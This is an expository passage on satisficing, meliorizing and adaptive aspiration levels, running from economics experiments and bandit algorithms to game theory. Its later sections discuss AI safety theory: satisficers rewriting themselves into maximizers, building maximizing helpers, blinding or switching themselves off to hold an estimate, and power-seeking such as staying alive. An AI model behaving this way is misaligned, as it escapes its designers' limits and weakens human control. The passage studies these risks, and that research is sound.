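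In *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues also found that people had trouble using their past choices and rewards to improve their strategy. They suggest that people can overcome a preference for the worse option if a cue shows a clear immediate outcome for the better one. Such a cue would help both people who fail to see the later benefit and people who see it but give it too little weight, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

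Outside the laboratory, people often know about the delayed effects. Many smokers are well aware that smoking harms their health, and Sims and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether continuing to smoke is rational.

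## Raising and lowering the aspiration

A fixed aspiration level can be too low, so the agent settles for a mediocre option, or too high, so it never accepts anything. In the example of the five offers, a threshold of 50 was too low and 95 was too high.

Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level change. In a passage of his 1955 paper that Wall quotes, he suggests that the level rises when an agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it finds them hard to find. Lowering the level eventually makes some option satisfactory, while raising it leaves only a few satisfactory options. Simon admitted that the principle was vague and that one could make it precise in several ways.

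### Learning the level from experience

One simple version makes the new level a weighted average of the old level and the latest payoff:

new level = λ × old level + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the aspiration level changes more slowly when λ is higher. Suppose a busker can play in the square, at the station or on the bridge, where she would earn 40, 60 and 90 a day, but she doesn't know these amounts. If a day's takings reach her aspiration level, she returns to the same place. Otherwise she moves on to the next. She begins in the square with a level of 100, and λ is 0.8.

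| Day | Place | Level before playing | Takings | Decision | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square | 100 | 40 | Move on | 88 |
| 2 | Station | 88 | 60 | Move on | 82.4 |
| 3 | Bridge | 82.4 | 90 | Stay | 83.9 |
| 4 | Bridge | 83.9 | 90 | Stay | 85.1 |

With a fixed level of 100, she would have kept moving forever. The speed of adjustment also affects where and when she settles. If λ were 0.2, her level would fall to 52 after one day in the square, and she would settle at the station, which yields 60. If λ were 0.99, she would leave the bridge ten times before settling there on day 33.

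The formula does not correct a level that starts too low. If the busker starts at 30, she is content with 40 in the square. Her level then rises towards 40 but never passes it, so she never tries the bridge. Simon's principle would raise her level if she noticed that better places were easy to find, but she has stopped looking. Daily variation in her takings can help, because a few good days may raise her level above what she earns on a bad one, and she then moves on. This variation can also make her leave the bridge after a bad day there.

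If λ is 1, the level never changes and the agent is an ordinary satisficer. If λ is 0, the level is the latest payoff, so an option passes if its payoff is at least as high as the last one. That resembles meliorizing, except that a single low payoff lowers the level, whereas a meliorizer would remember what its present plan is worth.

Adjustable aspiration levels can also be unstable. Wall simulated organizations whose managers searched among plans made up of yes/no features, like the bakery's, and adjusted both their aspiration levels and the number of plans they would examine. When the features depended more heavily on each other, the aspiration levels swung back and forth, sometimes falling below zero, and the managers searched so intensively that Wall considered the search potentially destabilizing.

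### Raising one aspiration at a time

The busker cares only about money, but the economist Reinhard Selten studied agents with several goals that they cannot trade off against each other. His aspiration adaptation theory goes back to a paper with Heinz Sauermann, and he set it out more formally in 1998. He explains it in a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten 2011), using the example of a firm that wants both profit and market share.

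The firm has an aspiration level for each goal, which it raises or lowers in steps. It also ranks the goals by urgency, and this ranking can change as the firm's position changes. If its current aspirations are feasible, the firm tries to raise the most urgent one by a step. If that is not feasible, it tries the next most urgent. When it cannot raise any of them, it carries out the plan that goes with its current aspirations. If the firm starts with aspirations that are not feasible, it lowers one of them step by step until they are feasible, and then tries to raise them again.

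Suppose a firm can achieve these combinations or anything less ambitious:

| Profit (millions) | Highest feasible market share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 10% |

In one example, a firm starts by aspiring to a profit of 1 million and a market share of 10%, and it can raise profit by 1 million or share by 5 percentage points at a time. If profit is always more urgent, it ends with 4 million and 10%. If share is always more urgent, it ends with 1 million and 30%. If share is more urgent only until it reaches 15%, the firm ends with 3 million and 15%. The theory does not rank these results, because the firm has no utility function that sets how much profit a larger share is worth.

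Each upward step improves one goal without a loss on any other, like the switches of the woman who left her bus only for something better on every forecast. But the firm doesn't get stuck as the bakery owner did at 000. Aspirations are minimums, so if the firm can meet a set of them, it can also meet any less demanding set. If some feasible combination were better on one goal and no worse on the others, the firm could raise its aspiration for that goal and leave the rest alone. When it can't raise any aspiration, no feasible combination on its scale is better on one goal without being worse on another.

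Selten and his colleagues tested the theory with a computerized business that subjects ran for fifty periods. The subjects chose their own goals, set aspirations for them and could ask the computer whether those aspirations were feasible. In 92% of periods they had more than one goal. The theory predicts that subjects will raise exactly one aspiration when they can, lower exactly one when their aspirations are not feasible, and otherwise go ahead with the plan. Selten reports that these predictions did well even after he allowed for how often they would have come true by chance. However, the software invited people to think in terms of aspirations, so the result is better evidence of how people adjust aspirations than of whether they would use them unprompted.

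In another experiment, subjects managed a financial institution that would almost certainly face a rare but severe crisis. Some set goals, such as the highest rate of loan defaults they wanted to be able to survive, and others only chose investments and borrowing. Those without goals took more and more risk as periods passed without a crisis, although they learned nothing from these periods about how bad a crisis would be. Those who set goals kept their risk steadier.

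### Improving enough to justify a move

The cost of switching can also raise an agent's standard, as it did for the meliorizer that paid 12 for each switch. Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, model an agent that moves from a position *x* to a position *y* only if

*t* × [*g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)] ≥ ξ × *C*(*x*, *y*)

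Here *g* is the value of a position per unit of time, *t* is how long the agent expects to enjoy the new one, *C* is the cost of moving and ξ is the share of that cost the agent counts. Suppose a tenant's flat is worth 50 a month to her and another is worth 56. If she expects to stay in the other flat for ten months, she gains 60 by moving, before the cost of the move. If moving costs 80, she stays where she is if she counts the full cost but moves if she counts only half.

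If moving is free, or if the agent ignores the cost, the rule accepts any option that is at least as good as the present one, which is meliorizing in its weak form. Otherwise the agent has to "improve enough", and its threshold is the value of its status quo plus a margin. For an agent whose present position is worth 50, the standards compare as follows:

| Rule | What an option must be worth |
|---|---|
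| Meliorizing, weak form | 50 |
| Improving by at least 10 | 60 |
| Satisficing with a fixed level of 75 | 75 |

The middle rule raises the agent's standard when the status quo improves, as meliorizing does, but rejects small improvements, as satisficing may. If the agent's position rises to 70, the three standards become 70, 80 and 75, so the agent with a margin now has the highest standard.

The margin limits the total distance the agent can move. Suppose the agent counts a cost of 2 for every kilometre it moves and enjoys each position for one period. Every move must then raise *g* by at least twice the distance. If the agent starts at a position worth 50 and no position is worth more than 100, its moves can total at most 25 kilometres, however many it makes. Attouch and Soubeyran prove that such a process converges when the value of positions has an upper limit and the cost of a move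 is at least proportional to its distance. The proof is harder if the cost grows with the square of the distance, because the cost of very short moves is then almost zero.

The agent may settle somewhere poor, though. If the value rises by only 1 per kilometre all the way to a distant peak, the agent never sets out, because it loses 2 for each kilometre it travels. It can therefore settle below any local optimum, even though every small step towards the peak would take it somewhere better. Whether this is a mistake depends on how long it would have enjoyed the peak. The journey isn't worthwhile for one period, but over ten periods the agent would gain 10 for each kilometre and still lose only 2.

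### Learning which actions are good enough

The busker learned what a place paid from a single day there, but often one try gives only a hint of an option's average reward. Researchers study this situation in bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, the agent chooses one of several actions and receives a random reward. It does not know any action's average reward beforehand.

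An agent that wants the best action can never stop checking the others, because the best one may have given poor rewards by chance. Its regret is the total gap, over all rounds, between the best action's average reward and the average reward of the action it chose. Without prior information about the rewards, the regret of any generally reliable method grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. At that rate, going from 1,000 rounds to 10,000 adds about as much regret as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

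A satisficer has an easier task. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, count only how far each chosen action falls short of a satisfaction level *S*:

total shortfall = sum over all rounds of max(*S* − average reward of the chosen action, 0)

Their simplest algorithm tries every action once. After that, it plays the action with the highest observed average if that average is at least *S*, and otherwise picks an action at random. They prove that if some action's true average is above *S*, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long the agent plays.

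To see why, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the level is 0.5, and the agent has a bad action that averages 0.4 and a good one that averages 0.7. After *n* tries, the probability that the bad action's observed average is still 0.5 or more is at most e^(−2*n* × 0.1²). These probabilities shrink so quickly that they add up to less than 50 over all values of *n*. On average, then, the bad action looks good enough after fewer than 50 of its tries. Each time the agent acts on that impression, its expected reward is 0.1 below the level, so the total loss is less than 5. The agent also loses something while the good action looks bad. The full limit that Michel and colleagues prove is about 25 here, regardless of the number of rounds.

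The agent has to keep watching its results. If it tested the actions for a while and then committed to one for good, it would have a small chance of picking the bad one and losing 0.1 in every later round.

The two measures count different things, so a finite shortfall doesn't mean that the satisficer earns more. If a third action averaged 0.9 and the agent settled on the one that averages 0.7, its shortfall would stop growing, but it would lose 0.2 a round by a maximizer's measure. A finite shortfall is valuable to someone who gains nothing from exceeding the level. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give the example of an online service that has to answer 99% of requests in time.

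Researchers disagreed at first about whether a finite shortfall was possible. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) showed that several satisficing problems were equivalent to standard maximizing ones and claimed that the shortfall must grow with the logarithm of time. Michel and colleagues trace the mistake to a result about agents that must find every action above the level, whereas a satisficer needs only one. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) had already reached a finite limit, which conflicted with the 2015 claim.

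Michel and colleagues' limit becomes useless when some bad actions are only just below the level, because telling them from good ones takes very long. This always happens if the agent can choose from a continuous range, such as every possible price for a product. To deal with this, Feng and colleagues use an ordinary learning algorithm to pick an action, which their own algorithm then tests repeatedly. Their algorithm keeps the action as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays at or above the level. Otherwise, the learning algorithm runs again, for longer, to pick another. Their limit depends on how far the best action exceeds the level, not on how close the bad ones come to it. A second version also makes very large shortfalls extremely unlikely, while keeping the expected shortfall finite.

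A satisficing rule can even find the best action with finite regret if someone gives it the right level. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a rule that always chooses the action with the highest score

number of tries × (observed average − aspiration level)

Suppose action 1 has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and action 2 has averaged 0.6 over two. If the aspiration level is 0.7, neither action is good enough. Their scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent picks action 2, which it knows less about. If the level is 0.3, both are good enough. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent picks action 1, which has the longer record. The agent therefore explores more when it is dissatisfied than when it is satisfied.

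Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on good-enough actions if any exist. If the aspiration level is halfway between the highest and second-highest average rewards, only the best action is good enough, and they argue that regret then stays finite. They acknowledge that their proof of this second result uses some approximations, and they support it with simulations. Setting the level this way requires knowing roughly the average rewards of the two best actions, which a maximizer would not normally know.

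### When the level is out of reach

If no action reaches the level, the agent's total shortfall grows in proportion to time, but the agent can still try to keep it as small as possible. A second algorithm by Michel and colleagues calculates an optimistic estimate for each action by adding a margin for uncertainty to its observed average. If no observed average reaches the level, the algorithm tries actions whose optimistic estimates do. Once all the optimistic estimates fall below the level, it looks for the best action in the standard way. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of time. If the level is attainable, its total shortfall is still finite.

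The rule of Tamatsukuri and Takahashi has no such fallback. Suppose two actions succeed 80% and 50% of the time and the aspiration level is 1. Both scores are negative, and each try lowers the score of the action tried, by an average of 0.2 for the better action and 0.5 for the worse. The agent always picks the action with the higher score, so it settles into trying the better action five times for every two tries of the worse one and continues this indefinitely. It loses about 0.09 a round compared with always choosing the better action.

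Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, lower the aspiration level as evidence comes in. They keep it above the best observed average, by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns more about the other actions. If the best action has averaged 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, an initial level of 1 falls to 0.76 after the agent has tried the rival ten times and to just over 0.60 after fifty, which leaves the agent little reason to go back to the rival.

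Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions and an initial aspiration level of 1. Regret rose at a constant rate when the level was fixed. When the level was adjusted, regret was lower than with a variant of the algorithm by Michel and colleagues. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that the adjustment always works, and the guarantee for a well-placed fixed level does not apply to a moving one.

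### How satisficers come to cooperate

In a game, what an agent earns also depends on other agents, who may be adjusting their own levels. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a player's payoff might be:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who maximizes the payoff of a single round therefore defects.

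Now suppose the players meet repeatedly, and each repeats an action that met their aspiration level and changes one that did not. If both have an aspiration level of 2 and both defect, they each earn 1, so both switch to cooperating. They then earn 3 each and keep cooperating. If only one cooperates at first, that player earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch to cooperating and continue to do so. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, or even that they are playing a game.

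The aspiration levels have to lie in the right range. If both are at or below 1, mutual defection is good enough and the players stay there. If both are above 3, even mutual cooperation disappoints them, and they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Levels that follow payoffs can correct this. With λ at 0.8 and both levels starting at 3.5, the players cooperate, defect, and then cooperate again. By then their levels have fallen to 2.92, so a payoff of 3 satisfies them.

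Fast adjustment can prevent cooperation. Suppose both levels start at 2, only one player cooperates, and λ is 0.2. The cooperator earns 0, so her level drops to 0.4 and she switches to defecting. Both now defect and earn 1. This satisfies her, but the other player's level has risen to 3.6, so he switches to cooperating and she exploits him. They keep taking turns exploiting each other, with a round of mutual defection in between, and average 1.5 a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. With these starting levels, they reach cooperation only if λ is above 0.5, because the exploited player's level must still be above 1 after she earns 0.

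Players who are already content with mutual defection will keep defecting even if their levels adjust slowly, since those levels settle at 1, just as the busker's settled at 40. A small disturbance can lead them to cooperate. Suppose λ is 0.9 and one player's level jumps from 1 to 1.2. She tries cooperating, earns 0 and goes back to defecting. Her attempt earned the other player 4 and raised his level to 1.3, so neither is now satisfied with 1. Both switch, and they cooperate from then on. If one player's level instead jumps from 3 to 3.2 during established cooperation, at least one player defects or is dissatisfied for five rounds, and then both return to cooperating for good.

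In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues modeled two players who may switch actions when their payoffs fall short of their aspirations. The probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspiration levels follow past payoffs and occasionally receive small random shocks. They proved that if the levels adjust slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. This is a long-run result, so the players may not cooperate soon.

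It also assumes that both players follow the rule. A player who starts by cooperating, with a level of 2 and λ at 0.9, alternates between the two actions against someone who always defects. She is exploited six times before her level falls far enough for her to accept a payoff of 1 and keep defecting. The adjustment limits her losses, but she still does worse than a player who defects from the start.

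### Satisficing equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution of a game, no player can do better by changing only their own action, so everyone is maximizing given what the others do. A satisficing equilibrium relaxes this requirement, and researchers have defined the term in different ways.

Stirling's version gives every option two scores. One measures how well the option serves the agent's goals, and the other measures what it costs. Each set of scores adds up to 1 over all the options. An option is good enough if its benefit score is at least *q* times its cost score, where *q* is a number that the agent can lower to accept more options. It is also an equilibrium if no other option is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Suppose the woman with the interview scores four ways across town like this, with *q* equal to 1:

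| Option | Benefit | Cost | Good enough? | Satisficing equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.15 | 0.12 | Yes | No, the bus is better on both |
| Bus | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Taxi | 0.35 | 0.58 | No | No |

When *q* is 1, at least one option always passes, because the benefit scores and the cost scores each add up to 1, so the benefit scores cannot all be lower than the cost scores. In a game, the options are combinations of everyone's actions, and one player's scores may depend on what the others want. This lets a player make allowances for others without having to treat their interests as her own.

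However, the method requires a lot of comparison, because the scores are shares of a total and adding an option changes all of them. If the woman also considered a helicopter, its very high cost would shrink the taxi's share of the total cost and could make the taxi good enough. Stirling's satisficer therefore needs the whole list of options, unlike Simon's.

Pradelski and Tarbush (2024) propose a simpler definition in *Satisficing Equilibrium*: each player must choose one of their *k* best actions, given what the others do. With *k* equal to 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. More than a third of games have no such equilibrium, but the paper shows that almost all have a satisficing equilibrium when *k* is 2. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both choose rock are each making their second-best choice, since paper would win and scissors would lose. Ranking the actions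 takes as much knowledge as finding the best one, and a second-best action can still be very bad if the best one is far better. A player with an aspiration level would reject such an action.

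## Whether an agent would keep its own rule

An agent that can rewrite its own program may use its decision rule to approve a different rule, and then any analysis of the old rule's behavior no longer applies to the agent. A rule is reflectively consistent if it can approve building another agent with the same rule. It is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not replace it.

Suppose the woman with the interview has an aspiration level of 75 and wants an app to choose her route. An app that takes the first route worth at least 75 will choose the train, at 78, or the taxi, at 92. Either is good enough for her, so she can approve an app that satisfices as she does. She can also approve an app that always finds the best route, since it will choose the taxi. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, and Arbital's *Reflective stability* uses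 it to illustrate the difference. The article's example of a stable feature is a goal. An AI that cares only about making paperclips will try to build only AIs that care about paperclips, so a stable feature need not be a good one.

Usage of "reflectively consistent" varies. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the term to a property if an AI that has it wants to keep it, a meaning closer to stability.

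An unstable rule is a concern even if the agent never changes itself. Arbital points out that a satisficer might build parts or separate machines that do not satisfice. The article on "other-izing" therefore calls for a rule other than maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing that a bounded agent can follow and that people would accept in a powerful AI built for limited tasks. The rule should be at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. Ideally, it would also have a setting for how hard the agent optimizes.

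### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to improve itself has an easy way to reach its threshold. His argument runs as follows:

1. The satisficer has some strategy that reaches its threshold.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function would achieve at least as much expected utility, because it could carry out that strategy or a better one.
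3. Becoming a maximizer therefore reaches the threshold too.
4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy as a satisficer.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximizer, unless its designers have very carefully prevented it from becoming one.

He allows one exception to the second premise: other agents might punish maximizers for being maximizers. Bounded agents are another exception. A chess program that tried to compare every line of play would run out of time and lose to a program that accepted a good move. A satisficer should therefore approve only a maximizer that can finish in the time available. Such a program may be easy to write, though, because replacing "stop at the first acceptable option" with "keep the best option found before the deadline" is a small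 change. This supports the fourth premise.

The argument shows that the rule permits a satisficer to become a maximizer, but does not show that it will. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option it finds will become a maximizer only if its suggester proposes this before any other acceptable option. One participant in the discussion asked why an agent that expected to reach its threshold as a satisficer would not stay one. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer might not reach the threshold, whereas becoming a maximizer would.

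Another participant thought the greater danger was that the satisficer would build a maximizing helper. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9 and it can stop. But if it has built a machine to gather materials and make as many paperclips as possible, that machine may carry on after the agent stops.

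Designers might try to prevent this by requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold. Armstrong objects that the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate.

### The game show

In one example from the discussion, a satisficer has to change. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10.

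As a satisficer, Sally will accept the 9 because it meets her target. She can foresee this before the toss, when her options compare as follows:

| What Sally does before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as she is | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Becomes a maximizer | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Raises her target to 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

If she stays as she is, her expected payoff falls short of her target of 9, but if she becomes a maximizer, it reaches 9. This happens because she applies the same target before and after the toss. Beforehand, she needs the chance of 10 to make up for the chance of 8, but once she has won, 8 is no longer possible and 9 is good enough.

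Choosing at random between accepting and refusing the 9 would not help. If she refuses with probability *r*, her expected utility before the toss is 8.5 + 0.5*r*, which reaches 9 only if she is certain to refuse.

The last row of the table shows that she does not need to become a maximizer, because she could remain a satisficer with a higher target. She has to change herself only if her original target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8.5 or less, she can stay as she is, and with a target above 9, no strategy is good enough.

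She could also avoid the problem by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and keeping to it. "Refuse the 9 if I win" is worth 9, so she can adopt that strategy without rewriting her rule. Participants called an agent that always chooses this way an updateless satisficer. Such an agent can differ from a maximizer. With a target of 8.5, it could choose either to accept or to refuse the 9, since both strategies meet the target, but with a target of 9 it has to act as a maximizer would. Armstrong adds that a bounded agent may be unable to work out all its later choices in advance, so it might still become a maximizer as a precaution.

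An agent with capped utility, by contrast, has good reason to keep its cap. If it counts every prize above 9 as 9, it expects 8.5 whether or not it refuses the first offer, so it gains nothing by becoming an ordinary maximizer. It may even lose, because an ordinary maximizer would take gambles that are worth little under the cap.

### Adding an upper limit

A satisficer has no upper limit on the expected utility it will accept, so it can approve a maximizer. A doubly bounded satisficer has both a lower and an upper limit, and accepts only options whose expected utility lies between them.

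Suppose the agent will see two prizes, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and will take one. Its expected value is 0.5 if it chooses at random and 2/3 if it always takes the larger prize. An agent with limits of 0.45 and 0.55 on expected value can choose at random but cannot become a maximizer. It could also take the larger prize only when both are worth more than 0.5 and otherwise choose at random, for an expected value of about 0.52. With limits of 0.62 and 0.72, however, it could become a maximizer but could not choose at random. The upper limit therefore rules out maximizing only if it is below a maximizer's expected value, which the designers may not know.

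Even a well-placed limit leaves a loophole if it applies only to expected utility. Suppose a maximizer would achieve a utility of 100, doing nothing would achieve 0, and the agent accepts any expected utility between 9 and 10. The agent could use a random draw to build the maximizer with a probability of 9.5% and otherwise do nothing, which would give an acceptable expected utility of 9.5.

The upper limit also does not rule out maximizers with other goals. If the agent can predict outcomes exactly, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a function that equals 1 when utility falls between the limits and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would not seek utility above the upper limit, but in an uncertain world it might go to great lengths to keep utility in that range.

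### Whether satisficers seek power

A satisficer might be dangerous even if it never becomes a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies whether different kinds of agent tend to keep their options open, for example by staying alive. An agent seeks power in this sense when it moves to a position from which it can reach a wide range of outcomes.

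In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, going left means immediate death from a ghost, while going right lets Pac-Man live and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. It can do this in six ways, and death gets each utility in two of them.

Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, among the options that reach its threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are acceptable. The table shows the chance that Pac-Man survives. It also includes a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option it finds and happens to consider dying before its other options.

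| Utility of dying | Maximizer | Satisficer that picks at random | Satisficer that considers dying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 33% |

On average, the satisficer that picks at random and the maximizer both survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The satisficer is more likely to survive than die in two of the six cases, and equally likely to survive or die in the other four.

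Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this. Suppose the outcomes that require power contain *n* separate copies of those that do not, meaning that swapping outcome labels turns one set into the other. Then, for any set of utilities, at least *n* times as many ways of assigning them to outcomes make the agent favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. This holds for maximizers, for satisficers that pick at random, and even for agents that minimize expected utility. Someone can redirect any of these agents from one outcome to another by swapping the outcomes' utilities.

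The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the way the satisficer picks an option. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option, so a suggester that always proposes dying first reverses the tendency. For much the same reason, the theorem covers quantilizers only if their base distribution gives every option the same probability, which excludes one that gives modest plans much more probability than others.

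The theorem also concerns agents that choose outcomes and can bring them about. A Pac-Man that moves at random isn't choosing a random outcome, just as a driver who turns the wheel at random isn't driving to a randomly chosen destination. Turner and Tadepalli show why ability matters with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where most possible final screens lie outside the first room. An early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave that room, so changing its reward could not make it go elsewhere.

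The theorem also counts every way of assigning the same utilities to the outcomes, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power against human interests. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. Still, the result undermines the hope that lowering an agent's standard from "best" to "good enough" would by itself make the agent less inclined to gather power.

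### How a meliorizer can approve a successor

A meliorizer that insists on proof has to show that building a successor is at least as good as following its own fallback policy. It usually cannot do this by predicting everything the successor will do, since the successor may be better at finding plans. Soares shows that the agent can manage without such predictions if it can prove four things:

1. The successor is a meliorizer of the same kind, which departs from its fallback policy only for an action it has proved to be at least as good.
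2. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's own.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. The agent's action really will install the successor.

Suppose the agent's fallback policy is worth 50. Its successor is equally likely to receive good or bad news, and the successor's fallback policy is worth 60 after good news and 44 after bad news, or 52 on average. The agent needs to know only that any plan the successor chooses instead of its fallback policy will be at least as good. It doesn't need to know that the successor might find a plan worth 90 after good news.

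The proof then takes three steps. The action does install the successor, so the action's value is the value of what the successor does. The successor's proofs are true, so what it does is worth at least as much as its fallback policy, which is worth 52. The agent's own fallback is worth 50, so building the successor is at least as good as that fallback.

If installation might fail, the agent has to include that risk in its calculation, and it can assume only that a successful installation yields the value of the successor's fallback policy. If that value is 52 and there is a 5% chance of a failure worth 0, the calculation gives 0.95 × 52 = 49.4, which is below 50, so the proof fails. This caution can keep an agent from making a good change, since the proof fails even if the successor would average 70 and make the attempt worth 66.5.

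Soares offers Botworld as a setting in which an agent could prove all the conditions it needs. Botworld is a simulated grid whose robots can build and program other robots. To prove them, an agent there would have to know the rules of its world well enough to reason about exactly what its actions will install.

### The Löbian obstacle

The hardest condition to meet is that the successor's proofs must be true. To approve a successor that uses the same system of logic, the agent would need to prove, within that system, that whatever the system proves is true.

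A consistent system cannot do this for all its statements. If it could, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1". It can also prove that 0 is not equal to 1, so it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in it. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do.

The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent using such a system could prove that any action, however bad, is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

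This is the Löbian obstacle. An agent that relies on proofs in a consistent system cannot use this argument to approve a successor that relies on the same system, even if the successor is an exact copy. The weak form of meliorizing lets an agent hand over to an equal, but the agent must still prove that the equal will choose well. A satisficer that requires proof would have similar trouble, because it must trust its successor's proofs that options reach the threshold.

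An agent can get around the obstacle by letting its successor use a weaker system. Suppose system 0 is standard set theory, which mathematicians already trust. System 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent using system 7 can approve a successor using system 6, which can approve one using system 5. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches system 0 and cannot use the argument again. An agent that starts with system 100 reaches the same limit after 100 rewrites.

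The infinite sequence of systems that Fallenstein described avoids this countdown, but each system trusts the next only for a restricted class of statements. Fallenstein and Soares show that this limited trust is enough for some agents with rewards spread over time. If later rewards count for less, so that their total has a limit, the agent can express a comparison of two policies as a series of claims about what happens in a finite time. These claims belong to the trusted class, so the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites, although it still has to move to a different system each time.

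Meliorizing is reflectively consistent because a meliorizer can approve another meliorizer. However, the known proofs do not show that an agent can keep its whole design, including its logic, unchanged.

### Whether a meliorizer would change its rule

A satisficer that has reached its threshold has no need to change its rule. A meliorizer is less likely to keep its rule, because it accepts any new one with higher expected utility. According to Arbital, meliorizing is probably not reflectively stable for this reason, since becoming a maximizer or something else might be such an improvement.

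In the example of the five offers, a meliorizer that could switch only once averaged 61.4, while a satisficer with a threshold of 80 always got the 90. A meliorizer that knew which offers were coming, but not in what order, would therefore adopt the satisficer's rule as an improvement. It would also get 90 by becoming a maximizer that planned for all five offers.

In other cases the meliorizer would keep its rule. When switching is free, it ends with 90 anyway, so no rule can do better. The strict form of meliorizing then forbids a change of rule, while the weak form permits a change to any rule that also ends with 90. If maximizing required extra computing that reduced the result by 5, the maximizer would expect only 85, and both forms would forbid the change.

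If an agent's status quo includes continuing to search, it has less to gain from a new rule, because it can already hold out for a better offer. So a meliorizing agent will keep its rule when it can see no better way of choosing, which is most likely when its version of the rule is already close to the best it could follow.

A meliorizer that requires proof before changing its rule may also keep that rule because it cannot prove that another is better. It could change its rule if it became better at finding proofs.

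### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem applies to formal proof, and Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to study when such agents would leave their later selves unchanged. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

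Their agents maximize expected utility using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

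An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse to pay, because by then paying would only lose it $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 on average. An agent that expected to refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself beforehand, much as Sally would, whereas an updateless agent would pay without needing to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting itself, if its results depend only on its behavior. For any policy with a rewrite, another policy produces the same behavior without one, so the two are equally good. The proof doesn't cover worlds that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, including Armstrong's exception, in which others punish maximizers.

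Demski and colleagues do not discuss satisficers or meliorizers, but this argument extends to both if they choose whole policies. If a policy with a rewrite reaches a satisficer's threshold or improves on a meliorizer's status quo, its counterpart without the rewrite does too. Neither agent ever has to rewrite itself, and breaking ties in favour of its present code would ensure that it doesn't. The agent would then keep its rule, but its behaviour might not stay moderate. Sally, for example, can keep her rule and still refuse the 9, as a maximizer would.

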